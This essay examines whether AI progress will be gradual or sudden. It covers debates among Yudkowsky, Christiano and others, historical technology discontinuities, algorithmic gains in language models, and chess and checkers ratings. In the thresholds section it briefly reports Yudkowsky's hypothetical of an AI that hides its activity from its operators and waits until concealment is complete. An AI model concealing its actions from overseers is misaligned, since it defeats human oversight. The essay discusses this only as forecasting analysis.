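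Language models are evidence against part of Hanson's case. Yudkowsky pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which handled many kinds of writing without a specialized tool for each. But Hanson was right that ideas would spread. Several companies now have models of similar ability, built largely with methods they all know.

### Copies, uneven skills and thresholds

In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) suspected she was missing something in the arguments AI Impacts had collected for a jump, because many people who had thought about the question still expected sudden progress. According to four of the arguments, AI's effects will jump even if the technology improves smoothly or nearly so.

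One argument for a sudden jump is that the first AGI could be copied many times. Developers use more compute to search for a design than to train one system, and more to train a system than to run it, so the hardware that produced the first AGI could run a huge number of copies at once. But the same was true of the system before it. If a million copies that score 95 are replaced by a million that score 100, the total score rises by about 5%, just as each copy's score does. Since copying only enlarges a jump that has another cause, it would matter most for an AI like the one Byrnes imagines, whose earlier versions nobody had bothered to use.

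The argument that uneven skills could cause a jump is harder to dismiss. A machine has to be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then it will be far better than people at some parts. When self-driving cars are safe enough for every road, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump as they spread. AI Impacts replies that one kind of process often replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. People can also use many of a machine's skills before it can replace them, as drivers do with navigation, but they can't gain its speed this way.

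Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much the exception for speed matters. If AI does a share p of a job instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p)

Automating half of a job doubles its speed, automating 90% makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Because the last few percent make such a large difference, *A slow takeoff might still look fast* expects people and AI working together to gain little compared with what AI could do alone. Christiano expected developers to reduce the human share of the work to a small contribution before removing it. If they halve that share every year, speed doubles every year without a jump. The argument for gradual progress is weakest where one step stays manual after the rest are automated, because automating that step would make speed jump.

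Payoff thresholds work differently. Boats may improve a little every year until one can reach the next island. The gun argument is the standard reply, since people who want to reach the island will spend heavily on boats before the trip is easy. This is persuasive for thresholds that people can see and want to cross, but it does not cover an example Yudkowsky gave. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would have reason not to act until it could hide all of it. Nobody would be investing in partial concealment, so investment would not smooth the change.

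The last of the four arguments is that human skill is itself the threshold. Where people do most of the work, an AI slightly worse than them might earn little and one slightly better might earn a fortune. AI Impacts answers that people vary widely in skill, and that an AI's advantage over them varies by task. An AI translator might be good enough for product descriptions years before anyone trusts it with contracts. Even if each employer switches from a person to a machine overnight, thousands of employers with different needs will switch at different times. AI Impacts would reconsider if people turned out to vary very little in some ability that matters almost everywhere.

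### Yudkowsky's replies in 2021

*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* recounts a Discord conversation in which Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to work out their disagreement. It began on September 14, 2021 and continued over several days, with others joining in. Yudkowsky made three general objections to the gradual view.

Yudkowsky complained that people can always find a smooth curve afterwards. "Trend lines permit anything," he wrote, and he predicted that if AI changed everything within minutes, any survivors would fit a hyperbola to the final three years and declare that nothing had departed from the trend. The objection is right about curves chosen in hindsight, like the hyperbola that removes the jumps from the warship data, but it doesn't apply to forecasts made in advance. Christiano offered to bet on almost any number Yudkowsky chose, and they had great trouble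 finding one. Yudkowsky claimed to know little about the years before AGI, and expected many existing trends to hold in the short run. They later agreed on a bet about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Yudkowsky objected that investors miss opportunities. The Wright brothers' work was a tiny part of all spending on transport, and no one had vaccine factories ready for Covid-19, though they would have been worth a great deal. Likewise, a trillion dollars could go into AI while a small group separately built the decisive prototype. This argument refutes any claim that every promising path already has enough funding. It has less bearing on how good the prototype would be when it first worked, and Christiano thought the historical record supported him on that point. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if spending on individual AGI projects passed $50 billion, an observer should start to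 think the world looked slightly more like the one Christiano described.

His most technical objection was that a smoothly changing input can cross a critical point. In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits causes an average of k more to split. If k is 0.999, the reaction shrinks to about 0.005% of its original size after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Each improvement in a self-improving AI might similarly lead to slightly less than one more, until a minor advance pushes that number above one.

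The mathematics is correct, and it shows that smooth causes don't always have smooth effects. But at k = 1.001 the reaction needs 693 generations to double. In a reactor, a generation can last a tiny fraction of a second. If each round of AI research took a month, doubling would take 58 years, and human researchers would improve AI much faster than it improved itself. Christiano expected AI to take over the research only once it could improve itself as fast as they could. AI's output, which had been doubling every year, would then double in six months, and then in three. A jump would require very short rounds, or a k that rose well above one almost at once. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the talks, suggested that the real disagreement was over how fast self-improvement would be at first. Both men expected that AI would initially be unable to transform itself and would later be able to do so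 in some finite time. Christiano thought that time would start out long and then fall steadily, while Yudkowsky thought it might be short from the start.

### Smooth scores and slow adoption

AI's record of progress may be smooth partly because of how researchers behave. Greenblatt's *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* gives the example of ImageNet, a test in which programs name what is in a photograph. In 2015, batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to make training more stable, cut the record error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%, yet removing it from later models would have greatly harmed them. Greenblatt suspects that its inventors stopped tuning their system once they had beaten the record, which made a large advance look tiny. He allows that this doesn't always happen, since residual connections, another advance of that period, seem to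 have beaten the record by a wide margin.

This weakens benchmark curves as evidence for gradual progress, but it is hard to say by how much. A commenter on the post noted that the people who build AGI will probably have similar incentives and will also publish small gains. Another commenter thought that filling in the curve does little to rule out a jump just before AGI.

*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* argues that most test scores have no natural scale, so the shape of a progress curve partly reflects how the test's designers awarded points. For example, a program that goes from 90% correct to 95% and then 97.5% seems to be slowing down, but its error rate has halved each time. Accuracy and error rate are both valid measures, but neither shows whether the underlying ability grew smoothly.

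The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities jump. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adopting those products, which depends on how quickly people, organizations and laws can change. Factories gained little from electricity until decades after the first power stations, when their owners redesigned whole production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy for similar reasons, with adoption especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

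Yudkowsky also expects regulation and habit to keep most AI out of the economy, but he concludes that there will be little economic warning before an AI arrives that is powerful enough to ignore these obstacles, because weaker AI will not have changed much. Slow adoption therefore makes effects gradual only for AI that needs customers, permits or cooperation. AI research needs these least, because a laboratory can use a new model on its own code the day training ends, and sales and output figures would show little of that work.

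The two camps differ on several questions of fact:

| Question | Those who expect gradual progress | Those who expect a jump | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How useful is a system that lacks the latest idea? | Nearly as useful | Often almost useless | Histories of inventions; tests that remove one method from a model |
| How large are the biggest single advances? | Worth a modest amount of extra compute | Occasionally worth more than all the rest | Records of algorithms; comparisons of old and new designs |
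| Do investors find the important path early? | Usually, once the prize is large | Often not | Spending before past breakthroughs |
| How wide is the human range? | Wide enough to take years to cross | Narrow | Ratings of game-playing programs; tests that include people of varied skill |
| Do abilities appear suddenly as training continues? | Rarely, on a graded measure | Sometimes | Repeated measurements during training |
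| What happens as AI takes over AI research? | Progress speeds up steadily | It passes a critical point | Measured research speed with and without AI |

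## How often progress has jumped in other technologies and in algorithms

Anyone who predicts a sudden leap in AI needs strong evidence that AI is different if other technologies rarely jump, but not if they often do. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis. It mostly picked areas that looked likely to contain a jump, so the rates of jumps it found are a loose upper bound for technology in general.

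Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a century. There were 88 such jumps in all, but most were in records too noisy or patchy for the break to be clear. Only ten events produced clear jumps of more than a century. They were an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship *Great Eastern*, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun, the intercontinental missile and a new superconductor.

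On average, large clear jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in a trend, although they made up only 1.4% of the data points. The rest of the progress came from smaller steps or from jumps too doubtful to count. Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

The kind of measure made a large difference:

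| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | Jumps over ten years | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product | Size of the largest ship | 16 | 73 | 4.6 |
| One technical feature | Brightness of artificial light | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Overall performance of a product | Cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Everything else | Books produced per century | 8 | 5 | 0.6 |

A designer who cares about only one feature can improve it a lot by sacrificing others, but overall performance is harder to improve this way. General intelligence is more like overall performance, while a score on one narrow test is more like a single feature. Six trends are a small sample, but the pattern fits the argument that value for money jumps less than any single feature does.

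### Bombs, cables, ships, penicillin and AlexNet

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme modern case. Engineers rate explosives by their power relative to an equal weight of TNT. Over about a thousand years, the best rating rose from around 0.5 to 2, or two doublings. Nuclear weapons raised it to roughly 4,500 in 1945, another eleven doublings. At the old pace, those eleven would have taken about 5,600 years, or about 7,000 by AI Impacts' own calculation. AI Impacts' rough cost estimates show no clear gain in explosive power per dollar.

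The bomb also comes close to what the missing-piece argument describes. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so a much smaller bomb of the same design would not have worked. Nor could anyone have invested in the idea early, because by the time physicists understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Still, that project did not produce a weapon until more than six years after the discovery of fission.

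The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 was a jump in speed only for short messages. Ships took over a week to carry a message between New York and London, while the cable could send 98 words in 16 hours. For a message of 140 characters, that was equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. A text of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also failed after about a month, and eight years passed before another one worked.

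Fitting a hyperbola removes the jumps in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships. But by the late 1860s that hyperbola was approaching infinite size, so anyone using it to forecast would soon have been badly wrong. The choice of curve matters just as much for the *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship that weighed about five times as much as any before it. The ship was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in warships, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere compared passenger ships by length and got about 40 years, the time until somebody built a longer one. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years. Its owners never filled its holds, and it ended up laying telegraph cable.

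AI Impacts found that penicillin, though famous as a breakthrough, did not cause a jump in progress against syphilis equal to even ten years at the earlier rate, measured by either American deaths or number of cases. Both fell steeply, but the fastest drop in deaths began slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. An earlier drug already worked about as well for patients who took it, though it was much more unpleasant. Treatment had been improving so quickly that even a very good new drug was not far above the trend.

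AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labeling photographs, is the case closest to modern AI. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4%. At the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, that 9.4-point drop would have taken almost four years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years early. AI Impacts also tried other ways of scaling the error rate, and none showed a ten-year jump.

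This result offers limited reassurance because the trend used for comparison covers only two years of contests. AlexNet also led most of the field to switch to neural networks, so a single advance can change the direction of AI research without coming near the ten-year threshold.

### Jumps that people could have seen coming

Four of the ten large clear jumps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Airplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping, so their speed did not count towards the record. The first nonstop flight, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace points out that if the Wright brothers' first airplane could have crossed the ocean at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships.

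The pattern recurred with intercontinental missiles in 1957. An unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do it was bound to be much faster than any airplane. Anyone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted this. The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's general reasoner, which improves unnoticed while specialized programs give better answers. The best available result can jump without a jump in the underlying technology, so approaches that are still behind are worth measuring.

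Jumps also tended to come with accelerations. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor discovery of 1987, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace describes this link as a quick observation that needs checking. Part of it may come from the method, which compares the first record after a trend steepens with the old, slower rate. Either way, a forecaster who sees a jump has reason to expect faster progress rather than a return to the old pace.

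### A count of ordinary technologies

AI Impacts could not tell how often an ordinary technology jumps, because it had searched specifically for jumps. Sempere tried to estimate this in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020). He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read about each one and judged for himself whether it had jumped. The list's editors presumably had not chosen the technologies with jumps in mind. He thought that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 19, or 24% of all 50 technologies, had big jumps, including aviation, printing, radar and transistors.

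Sempere did not measure his jumps in years, and he warned that his interest in the subject might lead him to see too many. For example, he counted the printing press as a big jump, whereas AI Impacts found the record of book prices too unclear to say. He guessed that a third of his twelve would pass AI Impacts' strictest test, which gave him 4 in 50, or 8%. The comparable figure for AI Impacts' trends was 32%, and most of the gap probably comes from how it chose them. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that it had studied eight of Sempere's technologies and found jumps in three, all large and clear. Eight cases are too few to settle the rate.

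Any such average may overstate AI's chance of a jump. Technologies may jump more often when they are young and few people work on them, and AI now has thousands of researchers and huge budgets.

Sempere's data give this objection little support. For eleven technologies, he worked out how many years passed before the first big jump, counting from the start of the technology or, for older ones, from 1750. The waits ranged from 13 to 163 years, and only four were under fifty. Explosives were a thousand years old when nuclear weapons arrived, and superconductors had been known for 76 years before the 1987 discovery. But both records came from new methods, nuclear fission for explosives and ceramic materials for superconductors. Progress on an old measure can jump when a young technology starts to compete on it. If Byrnes is right that an undiscovered algorithm will replace language models, their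 maturity doesn't make a jump much less likely.

A commenter under Sempere's post shared Yudkowsky's distrust of curves drawn in hindsight and thought the distinction between gradual and sudden progress was almost useless for AI. They suggested asking instead whether a change came too fast for large groups to react, and whether progress in ships looked continuous from Japan under the shoguns. Those are better questions for governments deciding how to prepare, but they don't address whether a measured curve will continue, which the historical counts can partly answer.

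### A few large ideas or many small ones

Much of AI is software, so the history of algorithms may be a better guide to its progress than the history of bridges or bombs. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers logic problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar planning problems, and machine learning. Better algorithms contributed between 50% and about 100% as much to progress as better hardware did. Improvement was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. For example, the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, partly because computers got faster.

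In contests for programs that test whether a logical formula can be true, performance rose by 5 to 15% a year overall, but gains on individual problems varied widely. Progress can therefore be smooth across a field even when it jumps on a particular task. Grace also warned that well-documented problems may have improved unusually fast.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion, finding that algorithms had "large, but infrequent improvements" while hardware improved smoothly. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods that solve the same problem exactly. After the original method, each family had an average of only 1.44 improvements.

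The improvements could be very large because they changed how the work grows with the size of the problem. Suppose one method needs n² steps to process n items and a better one needs n × log₂ n. For a million items, the better method cuts the work from a trillion steps to about 20 million, a factor of 50,000. For 16 items, it cuts the work only fourfold, from 256 steps to 64. Some families of algorithms improved even more. The obvious method for finding the best arrangement of a certain kind of search tree took exponential time, which made even modest cases impractical. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method that made much larger cases practical, and in the same year two other researchers reduced the work to about n × log n steps. Nobody has since found an exact method whose work grows more slowly.

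About 14% of the families saw transformations on this scale, while nearly half improved little or not at all. But Sherry and Thompson counted only discoveries that improved the growth rate in the worst case. Tuning that made a program twice as fast would not appear in their data, and such work accounts for much of what Grace measured. Both studies can be right, since a large idea may come once in decades while engineers keep making small gains in between.

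### Where the gains in language models came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier research had estimated that, because of better algorithms, a developer in 2023 needed only 1/22,000 of the compute required in 2012 to reach the same level of performance. To find out which ideas produced this gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, removed or replaced one method at a time, and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same loss.

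Most methods gave less than a twofold improvement, and their gains overlapped. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but all the changes together gave 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for methods left out of the tests still kept the total below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

Their proposed explanation is that some ideas become more valuable as models grow. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, the neural networks commonly used for text before 2017, to transformers. A modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The saving was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets, and they estimated it at 352-fold for 2023. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed another factor of 3.7, and all the smaller improvements together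 contributed a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to roughly 3,400.

Because these gains multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, two ideas supplied 88% of the progress the study could account for, and the transformer alone supplied 72%. This supports the view that a few insights matter far more than everything else. It also puts the transformer's value much higher than Christiano's guess that it was worth about as much as tripling the compute.

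The figures for 2023 are less certain than the results of the small experiments, because Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves far beyond the largest model they tested, which had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They also acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap, and Christiano's comparison was with a well-tuned predecessor. When they varied the difference between the two curves by 25% either way, the two big ideas still accounted for most of the gains.

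Even if the estimates are right, the transformer's 77-fold saving in compute was worth roughly three years of growth, not ten, because the compute budgets of notable models were growing about 4.1-fold a year. Much of the later benefit arrived gradually, as developers bought more compute. If a developer had been able to use 2023 budgets in 2017, the same idea would have had a much larger effect at once. This is a point in favor of Byrnes, who expects a new algorithm to arrive when enormous data centers already exist. A small test could also make such an algorithm look much less effective than it would be at scale, or even worse than existing methods.

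Because the transformer's advantage keeps growing, the pace of progress also depends on which older model is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same improvement added. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers because the series includes no new inventions. A smooth exponential curve of "algorithmic progress" can thus result largely from one old idea and rising budgets.

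### Seventy-seven records in a training race

The NanoGPT speedrun shows what progress looks like between big ideas. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) describes this public contest, in which people compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since the hardware and target stay the same, faster times reflect better methods or code.

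| Date | Record (minutes) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Starting point |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Better settings and a newer way to encode word order |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new rule for updating the model during training |
| November 19, 2024 | 5.03 | FlexAttention, a software tool that speeds up part of the transformer |
| January 16, 2025 | 2.99 | Several small changes together |
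| March 2026 | 1.43 | The 77th record |

METR (2026) classified all 77 records with the help of an AI model. Together, the records made training 31 times faster, cutting training time by an average of 4 to 5% per record. Changes that METR rated shallow or moderate produced a 21-fold speedup, or 89% of the total on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, two big ideas supplied 88% of the gains in language models from 2012 to 2023.

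The difference is mostly due to where each record starts. The speedrun began with a transformer and has kept the model small, so it can't measure the benefit of replacing LSTMs or of ideas that help only at large scale. Even Muon, METR's example of a breakthrough, cut the time by only about a fifth. Developers later used it in large models such as Kimi K2. FlexAttention cut the time by 30%, and the contestant who introduced it had mainly moved the code to a tool someone else had built.

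The pace varied widely. Contestants made training 15 times faster in the first eight months, largely by adopting methods that other researchers had already published. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds by the autumn. METR rated a third of the later records as new inventions, but only one of the first twenty, Muon. Wang (2026) reported in June that the company Recursive had lowered the record slightly, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, through its work on using AI to improve AI. METR cautions that the list leaves out failed attempts, so it gives little indication of how much effort each gain required.

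### How long hard problems stay unsolved

These records are of little use for predicting when a jump will happen. The eleven waits that Sempere collected average 88 years, from which he estimated that a technology that jumps at all has roughly a 1% chance of doing so each year. If a problem has a constant 1% chance of being solved each year, it has a 50% chance of being solved within 69 years and a 13% chance of lasting more than two centuries. Under that assumption, a problem that has been open for a long time is no more likely to be solved in the next year than a new one.

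The time it takes to prove famous mathematical conjectures varies widely, although the ones people remember are often those that stayed unproved for a long time. The four-color conjecture, which says that four colors are enough for any flat map, dates from 1852, and mathematicians proved it in 1976. Henri Poincaré's 1904 question about the shape of three-dimensional spaces took about a century to answer. Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, took more than 350 years to prove after Pierre de Fermat wrote it down around 1637.

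Researchers even had a number to track for Fermat's problem. By 1993 they had confirmed the claim for every exponent up to four million, but checking more exponents could never cover them all, and the count didn't indicate when a general proof would come. A more useful sign came in 1986, when Ken Ribet showed that the theorem would follow from part of another conjecture, about equations called elliptic curves. Andrew Wiles started work on that conjecture and completed the proof in 1994. Specialists had known for eight years that this route existed, though many of them thought the other conjecture was also out of reach.

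## Chess and checkers

A chess program's strength is far easier to track than progress toward proving Fermat's theorem, which nobody could measure. Chess programs regularly play each other and sometimes people, and the results give an Elo rating. These ratings cover almost seventy years, from beginner level to well beyond the world champion. Checkers ratings are patchier, but checkers has a definite endpoint, since researchers proved in 2007 how the game ends when neither player makes a mistake.

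### How the programs choose a move

The mathematician Claude Shannon set out the basic design of a chess program in 1950, and most strong programs for chess and checkers have followed it. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on, producing a branching structure called a game tree. It can rarely follow the branches to the end of the game, so it stops after a certain number of moves and applies an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is winning from such things as the number of pieces and how freely they can move. It then works backward from these estimates, assuming each player will choose their own best move, and picks the move with the best result.

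The tree of possible moves grows very quickly as a player looks further ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives an example in which each player always has 10 possible moves. Looking ahead four plies (a ply is one move by one player) then means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking ahead six means evaluating a million.

Alpha-beta pruning reduces this work without changing the answer. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that one reply to another move wins the program's queen. The second move is already worse than the first, so the program skips the remaining replies to it. With b possible moves in each position and a search d plies deep, the full tree has about b^d positions. In the best case, alpha-beta pruning examines only about b^(d/2). The million positions in the example shrink to a thousand,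 or the program can search twelve plies ahead by examining about as many positions as a full six-ply search. The best case requires the program to try the strongest moves first, so a good rule for ordering moves can help as much as a much faster computer.

Programs also rely on work done in advance. An opening book stores good moves for the start of the game. An endgame table lists every position with only a few pieces left and its correct result, so a search that reaches one of these positions no longer needs an estimate. For decades, the evaluation function was a formula that programmers adjusted by hand. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, a free program that has been among the strongest for years, added a small neural network that was trained on millions of positions and fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. In 2023 they removed the handwritten formula.

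### Chess ratings from 1957 to 2026

Alex Bernstein's 1957 program, which ran on an IBM mainframe, was the first that could play a complete game. It apparently played at about 800 Elo, the level of a human beginner. In 2006 Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on a home computer, when the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses these ratings to estimate that programs took about 49 years to cross the human range, gaining an average of 43 points a year. The starting point is uncertain, because AI Impacts found no source for the figure of 800 and another chart puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950.

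Other estimates of the pace are similar. Thompson and colleagues calculated 37.6 points a year from 1957 to 2019, and Grace about 50 a year over the four decades before 2013. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) describes the rise from the mid-1960s to 2011 as "strikingly linear".

The Swedish Chess Computer Association kept one of the best long records of chess programs' strength. It had programs play each other thousands of times and published a rating list until the end of 2023. The table shows how fast the top rating on that list rose.

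| Period | Top rating at start | Top rating at end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1997 | 1631 | 2418 | 61 |
| 1997–2006 | 2418 | 2902 | 54 |
| 2006–2020 | 2902 | 3573 | 48 |

Programs on the list passed the best human rating in 2006. Their improvement had been slowing slightly before then and continued to slow slightly afterward, with no sudden jump. People still had no trouble finding further improvements once the programs were better than any person.

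AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump of more than ten years' progress on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. The largest step came between the end of 2007 and the end of 2008, when the top rating rose from 2935 to 3238. At the earlier average of about 57 points a year, those 303 points would have taken a little over five years, so gaining them in one year put the list about four years ahead of trend. The association moved some programs to a much faster computer just as a new version of Rybka took the lead. The average program gained 120 points at the time, so better hardware probably explains a large part of the step.

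The top chess rating hardly changed in the five years after the jump, whereas in many other technologies progress sped up after one. This was partly because the association kept using the same computer. The top rating was 3241 in 2013. A forecast made in 2007 by extending the old trend would have been badly wrong in 2008 but only about 36 points too high in 2013.

In 2020, Stockfish's developers replaced a component that programmers had refined by hand for decades with a neural network, which makes that year a good test of whether a new kind of component causes a jump. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts Stockfish's gains into equivalent gains in computer speed, at about 100 Elo points per doubling, and its detailed chart of that one program has a clear step in 2020. But the top rating on the Swedish list of the best programs rose by only 44 points that year, slightly less than usual.

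METR examined a record of Stockfish's progress that excludes the effect of faster hardware. An outside tester uses one machine to play each development version against the same older version for 20,000 games. Stockfish gained about 675 points between 2013 and 2026, or roughly 50 a year. At 100 points per doubling of computer speed, running the program on a computer about a hundred times faster would give the same gain. METR looked for an acceleration in 2026, when language models had begun to make discoveries in other fields, and found none. Developers had credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

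### How much came from faster computers

Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to search, so a program needs exponentially more computing power to gain strength at a steady rate. In the 1970s, versions of the chess machine Belle played each other at different search depths, and each extra ply added about 200 Elo points. Grace reports that the gain shrank above a rating of 2000, and cites an estimate that a computer had to be six times as fast to search one ply deeper. At 200 points per ply, that estimate implies a gain of about 260 points for a computer ten times as fast. Thompson and colleagues found 242 points in the records of actual programs, and the designers of IBM's Deep Blue had planned on 200.

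Researchers disagree more about how much of the total came from hardware. Grace put it at roughly half, with a wide margin of error. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. That is probably too high an estimate of hardware's share, because software improved over the same decades, and comparing ratings with computing power attributes to hardware any software gains that came at the same time.

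A more direct test is to run modern software on an old computer. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that played at about 3400 on modern hardware, would have played at about 3000 on a home computer from 1997 and matched Kasparov on one from 1994. The top program on the Swedish list in 1997 was rated 2418 on a fairly similar machine. The gap between that program and Stockfish 8 on modern hardware is about 980 points, of which about 580 came from software and 400 from hardware. This split is rough because the ratings come from different scales, but it is much closer to Grace's estimate.

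By the same comparison, if somebody had written Stockfish 8 in 1997, the best rating on a home computer would have jumped at once by almost ten years' worth of progress. Byrnes expects this kind of jump, but programmers arrived at Stockfish 8 through a great many small improvements rather than one idea, and finding them took computing power as well. Since 2013, volunteers' computers have played more than 10 billion games to test proposed changes to Stockfish, which nobody could have done on the computers of 1997. A single change may need tens of thousands of games before the developers can tell whether it helps.

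### How steady progress led to a sudden defeat

Take again a program that gains 50 Elo points a year on an unchanging world champion, and suppose that the two play matches of 11 games. For simplicity no game ends in a draw, so whoever wins at least six games wins the match. If the program's chance of winning one game is p, then

chance of winning the match = sum of C(11, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(11 − k) for k = 6 to 11

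where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k games the program wins.

| Year | Program's rating compared with the champion's | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −200 | 24% | 3% |
| 2 | −100 | 36% | 17% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | +100 | 64% | 83% |
| 8 | +200 | 76% | 97% |

The program's rating rises by the same amount every year, but about 70% of the change in its chance of winning the match comes in the middle four years. Four years before the table starts, when the program was 400 points behind, it would have won about one match in 6,000. Anyone who followed only the matches would have seen the champion win easily for decades and then, within a few years, almost stop winning. Longer matches make the change more abrupt, because luck matters less.

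Deep Blue's development also appears to have been gradual. Its predecessor Deep Thought, built at Carnegie Mellon University, could examine about 700,000 positions a second. In 1988 it became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Several of its designers then moved to IBM, where they built Deep Blue, which used hundreds of special chess chips to examine 200 million positions a second. The designers estimated that each tenfold increase in speed added 200 rating points. By that estimate, the extra speed was worth about 490 points over nine years, or 55 a year, which is about the normal rate of improvement for chess machines.

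Kasparov won his first match against IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, although he lost the opening game (Internet Chess Club, 2025). IBM upgraded the machine, and in the rematch of May 1997 the players were level at 2½ points each before Deep Blue won the sixth and last game. IBM's *Deep Blue* calls the match an "inflection point in computing", but one game decided it, and the machine would have been just as strong if Kasparov had won that game. AI Impacts points out that the result did not prove that Deep Blue deserved a higher rating than Kasparov.

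Home computers took longer. In 1997 their best program was still more than 400 points short of 2851. Extending the Swedish list's trend from 1984 to 1997 would have given a date of about 2005 for reaching that rating, a year before they did. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, thought that an improved version of the special chip might let a desktop computer beat the champion. In 2006 a program on an ordinary desktop computer, without a special chip, beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik. The ratings were a good guide to when this would happen, unlike the 1997 match.

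### Samuel, Chinook and Tinsley

Christopher Strachey's checkers program first ran in July 1951 on a computer at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In the United States, Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved its evaluation function through practice, one of the earliest examples of machine learning. When he demonstrated it on television in February 1956, it could easily beat novices.

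In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's leading players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* quotes a much less flattering account. Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966, no recognized master had ever won that title, and he had never played in any of the most important tournaments. The story of the win nevertheless grew until people wrongly believed that computers had solved checkers. Most researchers on games turned to chess, and for decades few tried to build a championship-strength checkers program.

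Jonathan Schaeffer and others at the University of Alberta began building a checkers program called Chinook in 1989. They wanted it to beat Marion Tinsley, who lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995. In 1990 Chinook came second to him in the US championship, which qualified it for a match for the world title. The checkers federations did not want a machine to play for a human championship, so Tinsley resigned his title and signed up to play Chinook. The federations then created a separate championship for matches between people and machines. Tinsley won the match in London in 1992, with four wins to Chinook's two and 33 draws.

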